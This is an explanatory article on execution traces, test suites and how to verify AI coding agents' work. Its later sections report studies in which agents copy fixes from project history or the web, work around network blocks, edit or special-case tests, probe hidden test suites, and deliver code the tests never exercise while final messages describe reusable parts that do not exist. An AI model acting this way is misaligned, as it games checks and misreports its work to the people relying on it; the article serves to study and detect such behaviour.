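# Execution traces as verification signals for AI coding agents

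## What is an execution trace, and what does a test result leave out?

An execution trace is a record of what happened while a program ran. Programmers have long used traces for debugging. When a program returns a wrong number, the trace shows the step where the error first appeared. Now that AI systems write and change software on their own, researchers also use traces as evidence of whether that work is good.

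*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model that works in rounds. Given a task, the model requests one action, known as a tool call, such as running a shell command or editing a file. It gets the result back and then chooses the next action. The program that runs this loop and executes the calls is called the harness. When the loop ends, somebody has to judge the changed code.

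Code is usually checked with a test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A verifier is any procedure that judges whether work is correct. An output check is a verifier that examines only the finished code's results, as a test suite typically does.

Take a function that has to report whether the mean of a list of marks is at least 60. Its body has three lines:

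```
def passed(marks):
    total = sum(marks)
    mean = total / len(marks)
    return mean >= 60
```

A test might call it on [90, 80, 100] and expect True. Here is what happens inside during that call:

| Step | Line executed | total | mean | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `total = sum(marks)` | 270 | | |
| 2 | `mean = total / len(marks)` | 270 | 90 | |
| 3 | `return mean >= 60` | 270 | 90 | True |

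The test compares one cell of this table, the True at the bottom right, with the expected answer. It doesn't check the 270 or the 90, so any other function that returns True for this list also passes, even one that never computes a mean. More tests rule out more functions (a test on [10, 20, 30] rules out one that always returns True), but each test checks only one more return value.

### Rewards from test results

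Developers also train models on test results, and the information those results leave out starts to matter there. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For code, the reward can come from running the program. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and recommends compilation and test results as the main reward wherever code is testable, though it notes that pass/fail feedback is sparse. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to use execution feedback over several rounds on competitive programming problems, and reports large gains with about a tenth of the samples that earlier work needed.

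For agents that repair real repositories, a task in the set-up of Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, consists of the repository's initial state, a description of the issue and an executable verifier. The reward is 1 if the agent's final patch passes and 0 if it does not. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares them with each other. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on generating unit tests, gives the comparison in its simplest form: an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group. With four attempts,

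Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

Suppose one attempt passes and three fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one has −0.25, so training makes the passing attempt more likely and the failing ones less likely. The full version that Wu and colleagues give also divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 here, which changes the advantages to roughly +1.73 and −0.58 but keeps their order.

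If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt found the faulty function and another spent its time in the wrong directory. Every advantage is also 0 when all four pass, so the model again learns nothing.

The number also applies to the whole attempt. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) gives every token of an episode that episode's standardised reward, and its episodes run to tens of thousands of tokens. If a passing attempt contained three useless edits before the good one, the useless edits get the same reward. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens or actions were responsible for a result, and a pass or fail alone doesn't help solve it. Nor does it reveal reward hacking, where an attempt passes by some trick without doing the task, so the formula gives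 that attempt +0.75 too.

A record of the run could supply some of what a test result leaves out. But in this literature, "trace" refers to at least four different records. They come from different sources, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

### The program trace

The table above is a program trace, an ordered record of the statements a program executed and the values of its variables at each step. The language's interpreter or a tool hooked into it writes the trace.

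Python makes this easy. *How C trace functions really work*, a post by the developer of a coverage tool, explains that a tool registers a function with the interpreter, which then calls it on every function call, return, exception and line. Each time, the tool can read the local variables. Stopping at every line can make a program very slow, so it helps that Python 3.12 added a newer hook, *sys.monitoring*, which lets a tool turn off events where they aren't needed. It also reports branches. The newer hook's line event fires just before a line runs, so a tracer reads the 270 from step 1 only when step 2 is about to start.

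Coverage tools use the same hooks but record much less. The Python tool coverage.py records the file and number of each line that ran and, optionally, which pairs of lines ran consecutively. It does not record variable values, so its report on the marks function would show that all three lines ran but would not include the 270 or the 90. Coverage is good for finding code that no test reached, but it gives little information about what the code computed.

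Another way to get a trace is to add print statements to the program. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a project that builds training data from rewritten code, has a language model insert 15 to 25 trace points into each file, and each point prints a structured line when execution reaches it. This works in 14 programming languages, but the project discarded about 75% of the files because their traces were empty or differed across three runs with identical random seeds.

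Anyone who collects program traces at scale has to trim them. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) traced over 120 million Python functions to train a model on what code does when it runs. Its traces kept the local variables around each line but left out global variables and outside effects such as writing to a file, so a function whose whole purpose is to change a file would appear to do almost nothing. For solutions to programming contests, the team dropped any trace with more than 10,000 line events or more than a megabyte of data.

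Even a complete program trace does not show whether its values are correct. The 90 in the table is correct because it is the mean of those marks, and that knowledge comes from outside the trace. The trace also covers only the inputs that somebody ran, and it does not record how the code was written.

### The trajectory

The trajectory records how the code was written, listing the agent's actions in order and what each returned. The harness writes it, usually as a log of tool calls, because every call already passes through the harness. In a short trajectory for the marks function, the agent might read the test file, create the file with the function, run the tests, and get back "1 passed".

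The Meta team represents both kinds of trace as a sequence of actions and observations. In its Python data, the action is a line of code and the observation is the state of the local variables. In its agent data, which has about 3 million trajectories, the action is a shell command or a file edit and the observation is the environment's response. The variables inside the agent's code appear in a trajectory only if the agent printed them.

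A trajectory also omits what happens inside a tool call. If the agent runs a script, the log records the command and the printed output, but the script may have opened ten other files or contacted a server without any record in the log. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a declared shell command does not even prove that the corresponding process ran.

What a trace reveals also depends on what is logged. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) imagines an email agent under a rule about which messages it may answer, with a log that records only reading and sending mail. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and sends a reply. The log shows only the read and the send, which satisfy the rule, and omits the leak. The paper also shows that one run can produce two accurate logs, only one of which shows a rule violation. Suppose no agent may acquire a file twice without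 releasing it in between, and a parent agent hands a file it holds to a sub-agent. The log shows a violation if it places the parent's release after the sub-agent finishes, but not if it places the release before the sub-agent starts.

The reason for an action is often missing from the trace. Bobadilla and colleagues describe an agent that has to make a failing test suite pass and runs a one-line command that comments out line 22 of the test file. The same command could be an experiment to find out which assertion fails or a way to disable an assertion that the code cannot satisfy.

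### The host record

A host record is a record of the agent's run that the surrounding system makes and stores where the agent cannot write. A trajectory that meets these conditions is also a host record. The harness in *EPISTEME* takes a fingerprint of every file in the agent's workspace before and after each call, works out what changed, and appends the result to a journal outside the workspace. That journal contains a trajectory and is a host record. The same log in the agent's own working folder would only be a trajectory, since the agent could edit it. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, similarly builds its record of the files its agent produces from observation and keeps that record outside the agent's control.

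Other host records come from the operating system, which handles every process start, file access and network connection on the machine and keeps running counts of measures such as processor time and bytes sent. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects these events with eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. Its filter follows the agent's process and everything that process starts, so it also captures scripts launched by other scripts. This slowed the coding agent Claude Code by 2.9% on average across three developer tasks, but the figure is rough because there were only three runs per condition.

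Simpler trace collectors can miss more activity and also slow programs down more. Wong and Chen's portable collector takes samples at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and finishes between two samples. It increased running time by 62% to 409% on their three test workloads. These workloads differ from those of Zheng and colleagues, so the figures do not rank the two tools, but they do show that the slowdown from recording everything depends heavily on the method.

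A host record doesn't show the purpose of an action. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent writing a data-analysis script and a hijacked agent writing malware both appear at this level as a process writing to a file. *Agent-Warden* (2026), another kernel-level recorder, tracks which process touched which file and, by design, does not infer the agent's goal. It is also hard to match an effect to the action that caused it, especially when several agents share a machine. The optional matcher in *ExecWeave* links a command to a process only when exactly one process fits. Even then the link can be wrong, because the collector may have missed the true process.

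Keeping the record where the agent cannot write protects it from the agent, but the reader still has to trust the harness. *Hearsay* (2026), an examination of the records that agent harnesses keep, sets a stricter standard: an outsider should be able to check the log against something the harness did not write. A harness that only signs its own log does not meet this standard.

### The self-report and the predicted trace

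The self-report is what the agent says it did, in its final message, its stated reasoning or log files it wrote. "I implemented the function and all tests pass" is a self-report. A timestamped results file is also a self-report if the agent wrote it.

Self-reports can state the purpose of an action in words, which the other records mostly lack. Bobadilla and colleagues use this in a harness that blocks each shell command until the model has declared what kind of action it is and why. After the command runs, the harness compares the declared kind with the changes it observed in the files. This comparison is needed because a self-report cannot show that anything happened. A language model can write "all tests pass" without having run any tests.

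A language model's prediction of an execution trace is easy to mistake for a real one. Asked to go through the marks function line by line, a model will write out a table much like the one above, with 270, 90 and True in the right places. Because nothing ran, the table is not a trace, however exact its format. Papers do not always distinguish predicted traces from real ones. *The Double Life of Code World Models* (2025) prompts a model with "Simulate executing this Python program step-by-step" and treats its reply as the program's execution trace. The paper acknowledges that equivalent programs may get different traces this way.

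A model can often predict a program's output correctly. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested Meta's trace-trained model on short Python programs, and the model predicted the correct final output 85.0% of the time on one benchmark and 91.4% on another. Most of its errors on the first benchmark involved text strings. When Rahmani chained string operations together, accuracy fell from 75% for two operations to 25% for five. The model made no errors on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other types.

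On long programs, the model also made up next commands that were not in the program, and every state after that was wrong. Given the true command at each step, it still tracked the variables correctly 90% of the time after 128 steps. An interpreter doesn't make this error because it executes the program's actual lines. A stronger model would presumably make it less often, but its table would still describe a run that never took place. The table is therefore a self-report, and the way to check it is to run the program.

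## How can wrong code produce the right output?

Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in the marks function, so that it skips the first mark when it adds up the total:

```
def passed(marks):
    total = sum(marks[1:])
    mean = total / len(marks)
    return mean >= 60
```

In Python, `marks[1:]` means the list without its first item. The total for [90, 80, 100] should be 270, but this version adds only 80 and 100 and gets 180. Dividing by 3 gives a mean of 60 instead of 90. The pass mark is 60, so the function still returns True, and a test on this list passes. For [90, 80, 70], the total is 150 instead of 240 and the mean is 50 instead of 80, so the function wrongly returns False.

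| Marks | Total (correct / faulty) | Mean (correct / faulty) | Result (correct / faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [90, 80, 100] | 270 / 180 | 90 / 60 | True / True |
| [90, 80, 70] | 240 / 150 | 80 / 50 | True / False |
| [0, 90, 90] | 180 / 180 | 60 / 60 | True / True |

The last row passes for a different reason. Leaving out a zero doesn't change the total, so every value in the trace is correct even though the faulty line ran.

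### Execution, infection and propagation

In *PIE*, Voas (1992) identifies three conditions that must all hold for a test to expose a fault. The program must execute the faulty line (execution), the line must put a wrong value into the program's state (infection), and that value must reach the output (propagation). In the table, [0, 90, 90] does not infect the state, [90, 80, 100] infects it but the wrong value does not reach the output, and [90, 80, 70] meets all three conditions.

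The chance that a test exposes a fault is therefore the product of three probabilities, where the second assumes that the line ran and the third assumes that the state is wrong. Take a fault for which these are 1, 0.5 and 0.1:

1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

A single test has a 5% chance of exposing this fault, so the chance that 20 independent tests all miss it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The real chance is usually higher because tests written by one developer often resemble each other.

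If each test also checks the state right after the faulty line, the third condition no longer matters. One test then exposes the fault half the time, and 20 tests all miss it with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. Checking only the output would take about 270 tests to reach the same miss rate. But the state check needs the correct state to compare against, because a total of 180 doesn't look wrong on its own.

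Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, explain how to estimate the three probabilities for any line of a program. For execution, a tool runs the program on random inputs and counts how many reach the line. For infection, it makes a small change to the line, called a mutation, and compares the program's state after the original line with its state after the mutated one. If the states differ in 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate is 0.345. For propagation, it pauses the program after the line, overwrites a variable with a random value and lets the program continue. If the output changes in 3 of 10 runs, the estimate is 0.3. These estimates predict how easily testing could miss a fault on that line, whether or not the line has one.

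### Outputs that carry little information

Propagation fails so easily in the marks function because its last line turns a mean, which can take many values, into one of two answers. Clark and Hierons, in *Squeeziness*, call it a collision when two different inputs to a piece of code lead to the same output. In one of their examples, a program should add 2 to a number and then take the remainder after dividing by 4, but the faulty version multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2. Starting from 3, the correct program gets 5 and the faulty one gets 9. Both leave a remainder of 1, so the error doesn't show in the output.

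Their measure, squeeziness, is the amount of information that a function f destroys:

Sq(f) = H(I) − H(O)

Here H is entropy, a measure of information in bits, I is the input and O is the output. Suppose the mean in the marks function is a whole number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The input to the last line then carries log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits. Of the 101 possible means, 41 give True and 60 give False, so the output carries about 0.97 bits. The line therefore has a squeeziness of about 5.7 bits. A function that returned the mean itself would have a squeeziness of 0, and any wrong mean would show in its output.

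Clark and Hierons also give a formula for the chance that two different inputs collide. For this line it is

(41 × 40 + 60 × 59) / (101 × 100) ≈ 0.51

so replacing the correct mean with a different one at random would go unnoticed about half the time. Real faults don't choose values at random, though, and small errors are much harder to notice here. If a fault lowered every mean by one point, the answer would change only when the correct mean was exactly 60.

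In simulations with randomly generated functions rather than real programs, Clark and Hierons found correlations above 0.96 between squeeziness and the chance of a collision. An older measure, the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs, had correlations between 0.58 and 0.89. In *Normalised squeeziness and failed error propagation*, Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019) showed that the original version of squeeziness is unsuitable for comparing programs with different input domains, and proposed a normalised version. Patel, Hierons and Clark later found a strong rank correlation between the normalised version and the chance that a corrupted state stays hidden, though they estimated this chance with mutations, not faults made by developers.

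### How often real faults stay hidden

A program can run a faulty line and still give the right output, which programmers call coincidental correctness. In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) measured how common this is in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from six Java projects. For each of 395 faults, they added code that reported when a test reached the fault and when the fault corrupted the program's state.

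Across all the faults, 930 tests failed and 35,466 passed despite a corrupted state. Another 56,274 tests reached the fault but passed without corrupting the state. Much of this comes from one project, the Closure compiler, which has a huge number of tests. Without it, the tests that passed with a corrupted state outnumber the failing ones by about 7 to 1 instead of 38 to 1. But either way, they make up about 30% of the tests that entered the faulty method.

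Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, studied the same benchmark and got what looks like the opposite result. They generated up to 1,000 tests for each faulty method, ran each test on both the faulty and the fixed version, and compared the two program traces. In 139,010 of the 258,372 runs, the fault had an effect that was visible from outside the method. In the rest they found no corrupted state at all. So there was not a single run in which a method corrupted its state and hid it. (They did not compare values inside loops, so an error that came and went within a loop would not have counted.)

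The two studies checked output differently. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything the method returned or changed with what the fixed version did, which is like having a perfect test. Abou Assi and colleagues used the developers' own tests, which check only selected values and often run a lot of other code after the faulty method. In a smaller experiment on two other programs, they found that wrong values disappeared only after the faulty method ended. Both results suggest that real errors usually spread beyond the method that caused them, then disappear in later code or go unchecked.

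Jahangirova and colleagues also tested the Closure compiler as a whole, comparing only its final output. In 60 of 528 runs (11.4%), an error occurred but did not show in the output. This figure is unreliable because 41 of the 60 runs came from one fault, but it fits the idea that a longer path to the output gives an error more chances to disappear.

The marks function is therefore unusual in hiding a corrupted state within a single short method. Jahangirova and colleagues describe a similar function, but they found only one real fault that behaved that way, in 8 of the Closure compiler runs. Mutations, which are artificial faults, did so more often. The error was not visible outside the method in 3.7% of runs with mutations, so estimates based on them may exaggerate the problem for small pieces of code.

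### Patches that survive because they pass

The developers who made the Defects4J faults weren't trying to get past the tests. But a system that generates many candidate patches and keeps the ones that pass favours faults that the tests can't expose. Researchers in automated program repair call this overfitting, meaning that a patch passes the tests but doesn't behave as the developers wanted. Overfitting can happen without any intent, but an agent can also get past tests deliberately by special-casing their inputs.

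Overfitting was a problem long before coding agents. GenProg, an early repair system, edited faulty C programs and searched for a version that passed every test. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches and found a correct one for only 2 defects. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches gave the right outputs even on the test inputs. Some of the tests checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which signals success to the operating system, so a patched program could pass regardless of what it printed.

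GenProg produced 110 patches that gave the right outputs on the test inputs, but 104 of them amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for 3, compared with 2. When the team fixed the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg on those cases, GenProg produced no patches, correct or incorrect.

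Coding agents read the code and the description of the problem, so there is no reason to expect them to delete functionality at the same rate. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches from three agent systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark accepts a patch if it passes the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues first ran all the other test files in each project. On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed a test that the developers' fix passed.

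PatchDiff is a tool that looks for differences between an agent's patch and the developers' fix that existing tests miss. It records which functions call which while the existing tests run, and uses this to find functions that lead to the patched code. A language model then writes new tests for those functions, aiming for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. To rule out unreliable tests, the tool runs each one 20 times on both versions. It found a difference for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

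For example, in the geometry code of SymPy, a mathematics library, a check for imaginary coordinates wrongly raised an error for ordinary points when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The developers corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the error but also let the program accept points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests didn't try such a point with the setting off. In Voas's terms, the faulty code ran in those tests but did not corrupt the state, so exposing the fault required a new input, and checking the state during the same tests would not have helped.

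A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, because an issue description often allows more than one reasonable behaviour. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. Half of the wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. If the sample is representative, about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by a little over 6 percentage points. Differences came more often from changes the agent added (27.3% of the sample) than from changes it left out (5.2%), a different pattern from GenProg's deletions.

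Some tests in newer benchmarks also accept incomplete work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviews SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Human reviewers chose tests that check too little as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks. In a review by AI agents with a final human judgment, the figure was 4.1%. The gap suggests that it is hard to agree on what a complete fix includes.

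### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of the tasks. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model struggled with, but it means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

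The most common problem, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required a particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A solution that works but has no function of that name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a function for finding modular roots, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, so a model that does exactly what the description asks still fails.

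Rejecting correct code is especially harmful in training because, whenever another attempt passes, the model becomes less likely to produce the rejected code. A model might also pass because it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. On one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly recalled the software version that introduced it.

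A record of the run can help explain a wrong rejection. In the `get_annotation` case, the log contains an import error and no result from the new code, so a reader can see that the tests stopped before evaluating it. But checking intermediate values could create more wrong rejections. For example, the marks function could compare the total with 60 times the number of marks instead of calculating the mean. On [90, 80, 100], it would compare 270 with 180 and correctly return True. A check that requires a mean of 90 would reject this version, even though it gives the right answer for every list of marks.

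### How far better tests would go

Better tests would probably catch most of these faults without anyone looking inside the program. For the faulty marks function, a test on [60, 60, 60], where the correct mean is exactly on the pass mark, exposes the fault because the function computes a total of 120 and a mean of 40, then returns False. Testers routinely choose such boundary values. Putting the mean in its own function and testing that would expose the fault even on [90, 80, 100], because the function returns 60 instead of 90. Voas and Miller similarly advise designers to let modules return more of their internal state, even though this goes against the usual advice to hide it.

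The studies of real code support the same conclusion. Jahangirova and colleagues conclude that Java developers who test individual classes would do better to strengthen the checks on what a method returns and changes than to add checks in the middle of it. In the SWE-bench study, the tests that caught 7.8% of the accepted patches already existed, but the benchmark didn't run them. An ordinary test could also detect every difference that PatchDiff found, once the tool had the right input.

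Generating many tests may not be enough to find that input. Wang and colleagues tried two general-purpose test generators on 133 patches, and neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56. The comparison is a little unfair because the two generators often produced no tests, mostly due to crashes and trouble setting up the projects.

Better tests also seem to help in training. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) build tasks by removing a working feature from an existing project and asking an agent to rewrite it. They run the original code to get the expected answers, and an AI agent removes test requirements that the task description doesn't support. A coding agent then attempts each task four times, and a reviewing agent looks for wrong solutions that pass and correct ones that fail. The team discards any task where the reviewing agent finds either. Training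 on about 3,000 of the remaining tasks gave better results on three sets of test problems than training on about 8,000 tasks without the cleaning and filtering. But the filtering also removed tasks with leaked solutions and tasks that were too easy or too hard for the screening model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better tests.

The case is weaker for whole systems, where Jahangirova and colleagues themselves recommend checking intermediate results. Better tests also need a source of correct answers, just as a check on the state does. Ye and colleagues can get them by running the original feature, but an agent adding a new feature has no original to run.

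## What do runtime records show about agents whose code passed?

Even a test suite that rejects all incorrect code would pass a correct patch that the agent had copied. The trajectory can reveal the copying because it includes the agent's earlier searches and downloads. Researchers have also used trajectories and runtime checks to find agents that wrote code to pass the tests rather than solve the problem, and agents that delivered code the tests never ran.

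### When the agent looked up the answer

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use issues that developers have already fixed, and sometimes the fix comes with the task. The projects use Git, which stores every past version of their files. To build a task, somebody usually copies the whole project with its history and resets it to the version just before the fix. The reset doesn't delete the later versions, so an agent that searches the history can find the developers' fix and copy it.

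*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. The SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks. In the trajectories, they found the agent searching the project history for words from the task, opening the later fix, which it called "exactly what we need", and printing it in full.

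Poolside removed the later versions, and the agent looked elsewhere. It tried to download the project from GitHub, which hosts most of these projects. When the team blocked GitHub, the agent tried web archives and sites that distribute software packages. Not all of these attempts worked. The team also found a case it could not classify, in which the agent read someone's solution to a related problem and used it as inspiration, as human programmers often do.

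Adams and colleagues do not say what share of the passing runs relied on a copied fix. Jain gives a figure for a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer 2.5. Cursor built a monitor, a model that reads trajectories and flags suspect behaviour, and ran it on 731 SWE-bench Pro trajectories from Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Without seeing which runs had passed, the monitor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Across all trajectories, 57% involved copying from the public web and 9% from the project history.

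Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and network access blocked, except for package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, it passed about 55% of all tasks that way (0.63 × 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points when the network was closed. Assuming that the monitor was right and that closing the network did no other harm, the model could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. A copied fix is therefore poor evidence that the model could not have written its own.

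Jain does not report how often the monitor was wrong, and Cursor has a reason to criticise public benchmarks because it promotes a private one. But Cursor's own model lost the most points of any in the study, which does not serve the company's interest. The losses also varied with effort setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at its highest effort setting and 4.0 at medium effort. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points.

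*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents still look for existing solutions when none are available. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents had read-only access to files and no network access, and Gui had removed all later versions from the project histories. No lookup could succeed, so the study measures only whether agents tried.

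Nearly every model made some attempts to find an existing fix. They searched the history for a later fix, then Git's internal storage for versions that no longer had a name, and then the rest of the machine. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a timing bug in the Linux kernel. It reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an old version and that the fix might still be there. It searched the history and the disk and tried the network, which was blocked. It found nothing and went back to planning its own fix. Only two tasks had no such attempts, and both were small: correcting an email address in a file header and adding a missing file-type label for an image format.

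Kimi K2.7 Code was flagged for suspicious behaviour on one of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while each of the two MiniMax models was flagged on nine. These counts include some behaviour that is hard to distinguish from ordinary work, such as listing the libraries installed on the machine. Gui acknowledges this for the only task on which Kimi K2.7 Code was flagged, where the agents had to repair an FFmpeg build failure and had good reason to check which packages were installed.

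It was also the only task on which Gui flagged Claude Opus 4.8. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem, but that is hard to reconcile with the 63% that Jain reports for the same model. The two studies used different tasks, tools and prompts, and Jain notes that attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. The same model may look up answers in one set-up and rarely try to in another, but neither study isolates the reason.

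Gui's general explanation is that models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, because copying the fix earns the same reward as solving the problem, but Gui did not train any models to test it. Leaks and similar weaknesses seem to be common. Gui cites an audit in which Berkeley researchers used a tool called BenchJack and found exploitable flaws in nearly all the agent benchmarks they examined.

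### When the agent answered the test instead of the problem

Patches that pass the tests without solving the problem are usually hard to count because somebody has to judge each passing patch. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests so that no correct solution can pass.

The marks function has a test that expects True for [90, 80, 100]. Changing the test to expect False makes the task impossible, and so does adding a second test that expects False for the same list, because the two tests then contradict each other. The agent's instructions are to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent can pass the tests only by breaking these instructions, for example by special-casing that list.

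Zhong and colleagues made 349 tasks of each type from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each type from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that the developers' original fix failed the new tests. The agents could read and edit the tests, as they often can in real projects, and could submit up to ten times.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. But GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with a changed test.

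The trajectories show that on the contradictory SWE-bench tests, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Besides editing tests and special-casing, they changed how the program compares values, or made it keep track of earlier calls so that it could return a different result when called again with the same input.

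A pass shows that the agent broke the instructions, but not why. In one task, an agent had to stop database code from using outdated setting names, while the changed test required the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the old name priority and said that this kept the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. An agent might also take a changed test as a correction to the description. That reading is harder to defend when the tests contradict each other, since no ordinary function can return both True and False for the same list.

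Cheating rates also depend heavily on what the agent is told. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. A strict prompt helped much less on the SWE-bench tasks, where the rate fell from 66% to 54%. Letting agents flag a SWE-bench task for a human and stop cut the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the cheating therefore seems to come from giving the agent no acceptable way to give up.

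Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks, whereas Gui found more attempts to cheat on hard tasks. These results may be compatible, because ImpossibleBench counts only cheats that work, and an agent can probably make a cheat work more easily in code it understands.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero in ImpossibleBench, though it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Hiding tests only helps if the agent can't access them, and newer models have tried to. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol making submissions designed to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. One agent in Jain's audit obtained hidden test files and special-cased the error message the tests checked for. These are individual cases, so they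 don't show whether newer models cheat more or less often than the 2025 models in ImpossibleBench.

### When the delivered code never ran

An agent can also pass fair tests without tricks while the code that the user asked for does nothing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a web table component that lets people sort rows, select them and resize columns. The original was written in React, and the agents had to rebuild it in Angular, another web framework, as a library that other developers could reuse.

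A library like this appears on screen only when a page uses it, so the 222 tests click headers and drag columns on a demo page in a browser. The demo should call the library for all of this, but the tests can't detect whether it does. If the demo sorts rows with its own code, the rows still end up in the right order.

The study used GitHub's Copilot CLI with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model made three attempts without access to the tests and six in which it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not read their code.

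Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real libraries with features missing and scored between 148 and 189 out of 222. With access, 11 of the 12 attempts scored 221 or 222, but in 7 of those 11, the demo did some of the library's work itself. In the remaining attempt, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, built a real library and scored 161.

Ma and colleagues examined four features (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) in each of the 12 attempts with access. In 12 of these 48 cases, the library had its own version of the feature but the demo never used it. In another 8, the library had no working version. One GPT-5.5 attempt was a single 1,758-line file with no library, although its final message listed reusable parts for sorting and selection.

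To confirm that the unused code really was unused, the team disabled it. They replaced the library's method for a feature with one that does nothing, then ran the tests for that feature again. If the demo relies on the library, some tests should now fail. This is what happened in five of the cases:

| Model | Feature | Did the demo use the library? | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
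| GPT-5.5 | Resizing | No | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | Selection | No | 62 of 62 | 62 of 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Resizing | Yes | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Keyboard navigation | Yes | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | Keyboard navigation | Yes | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

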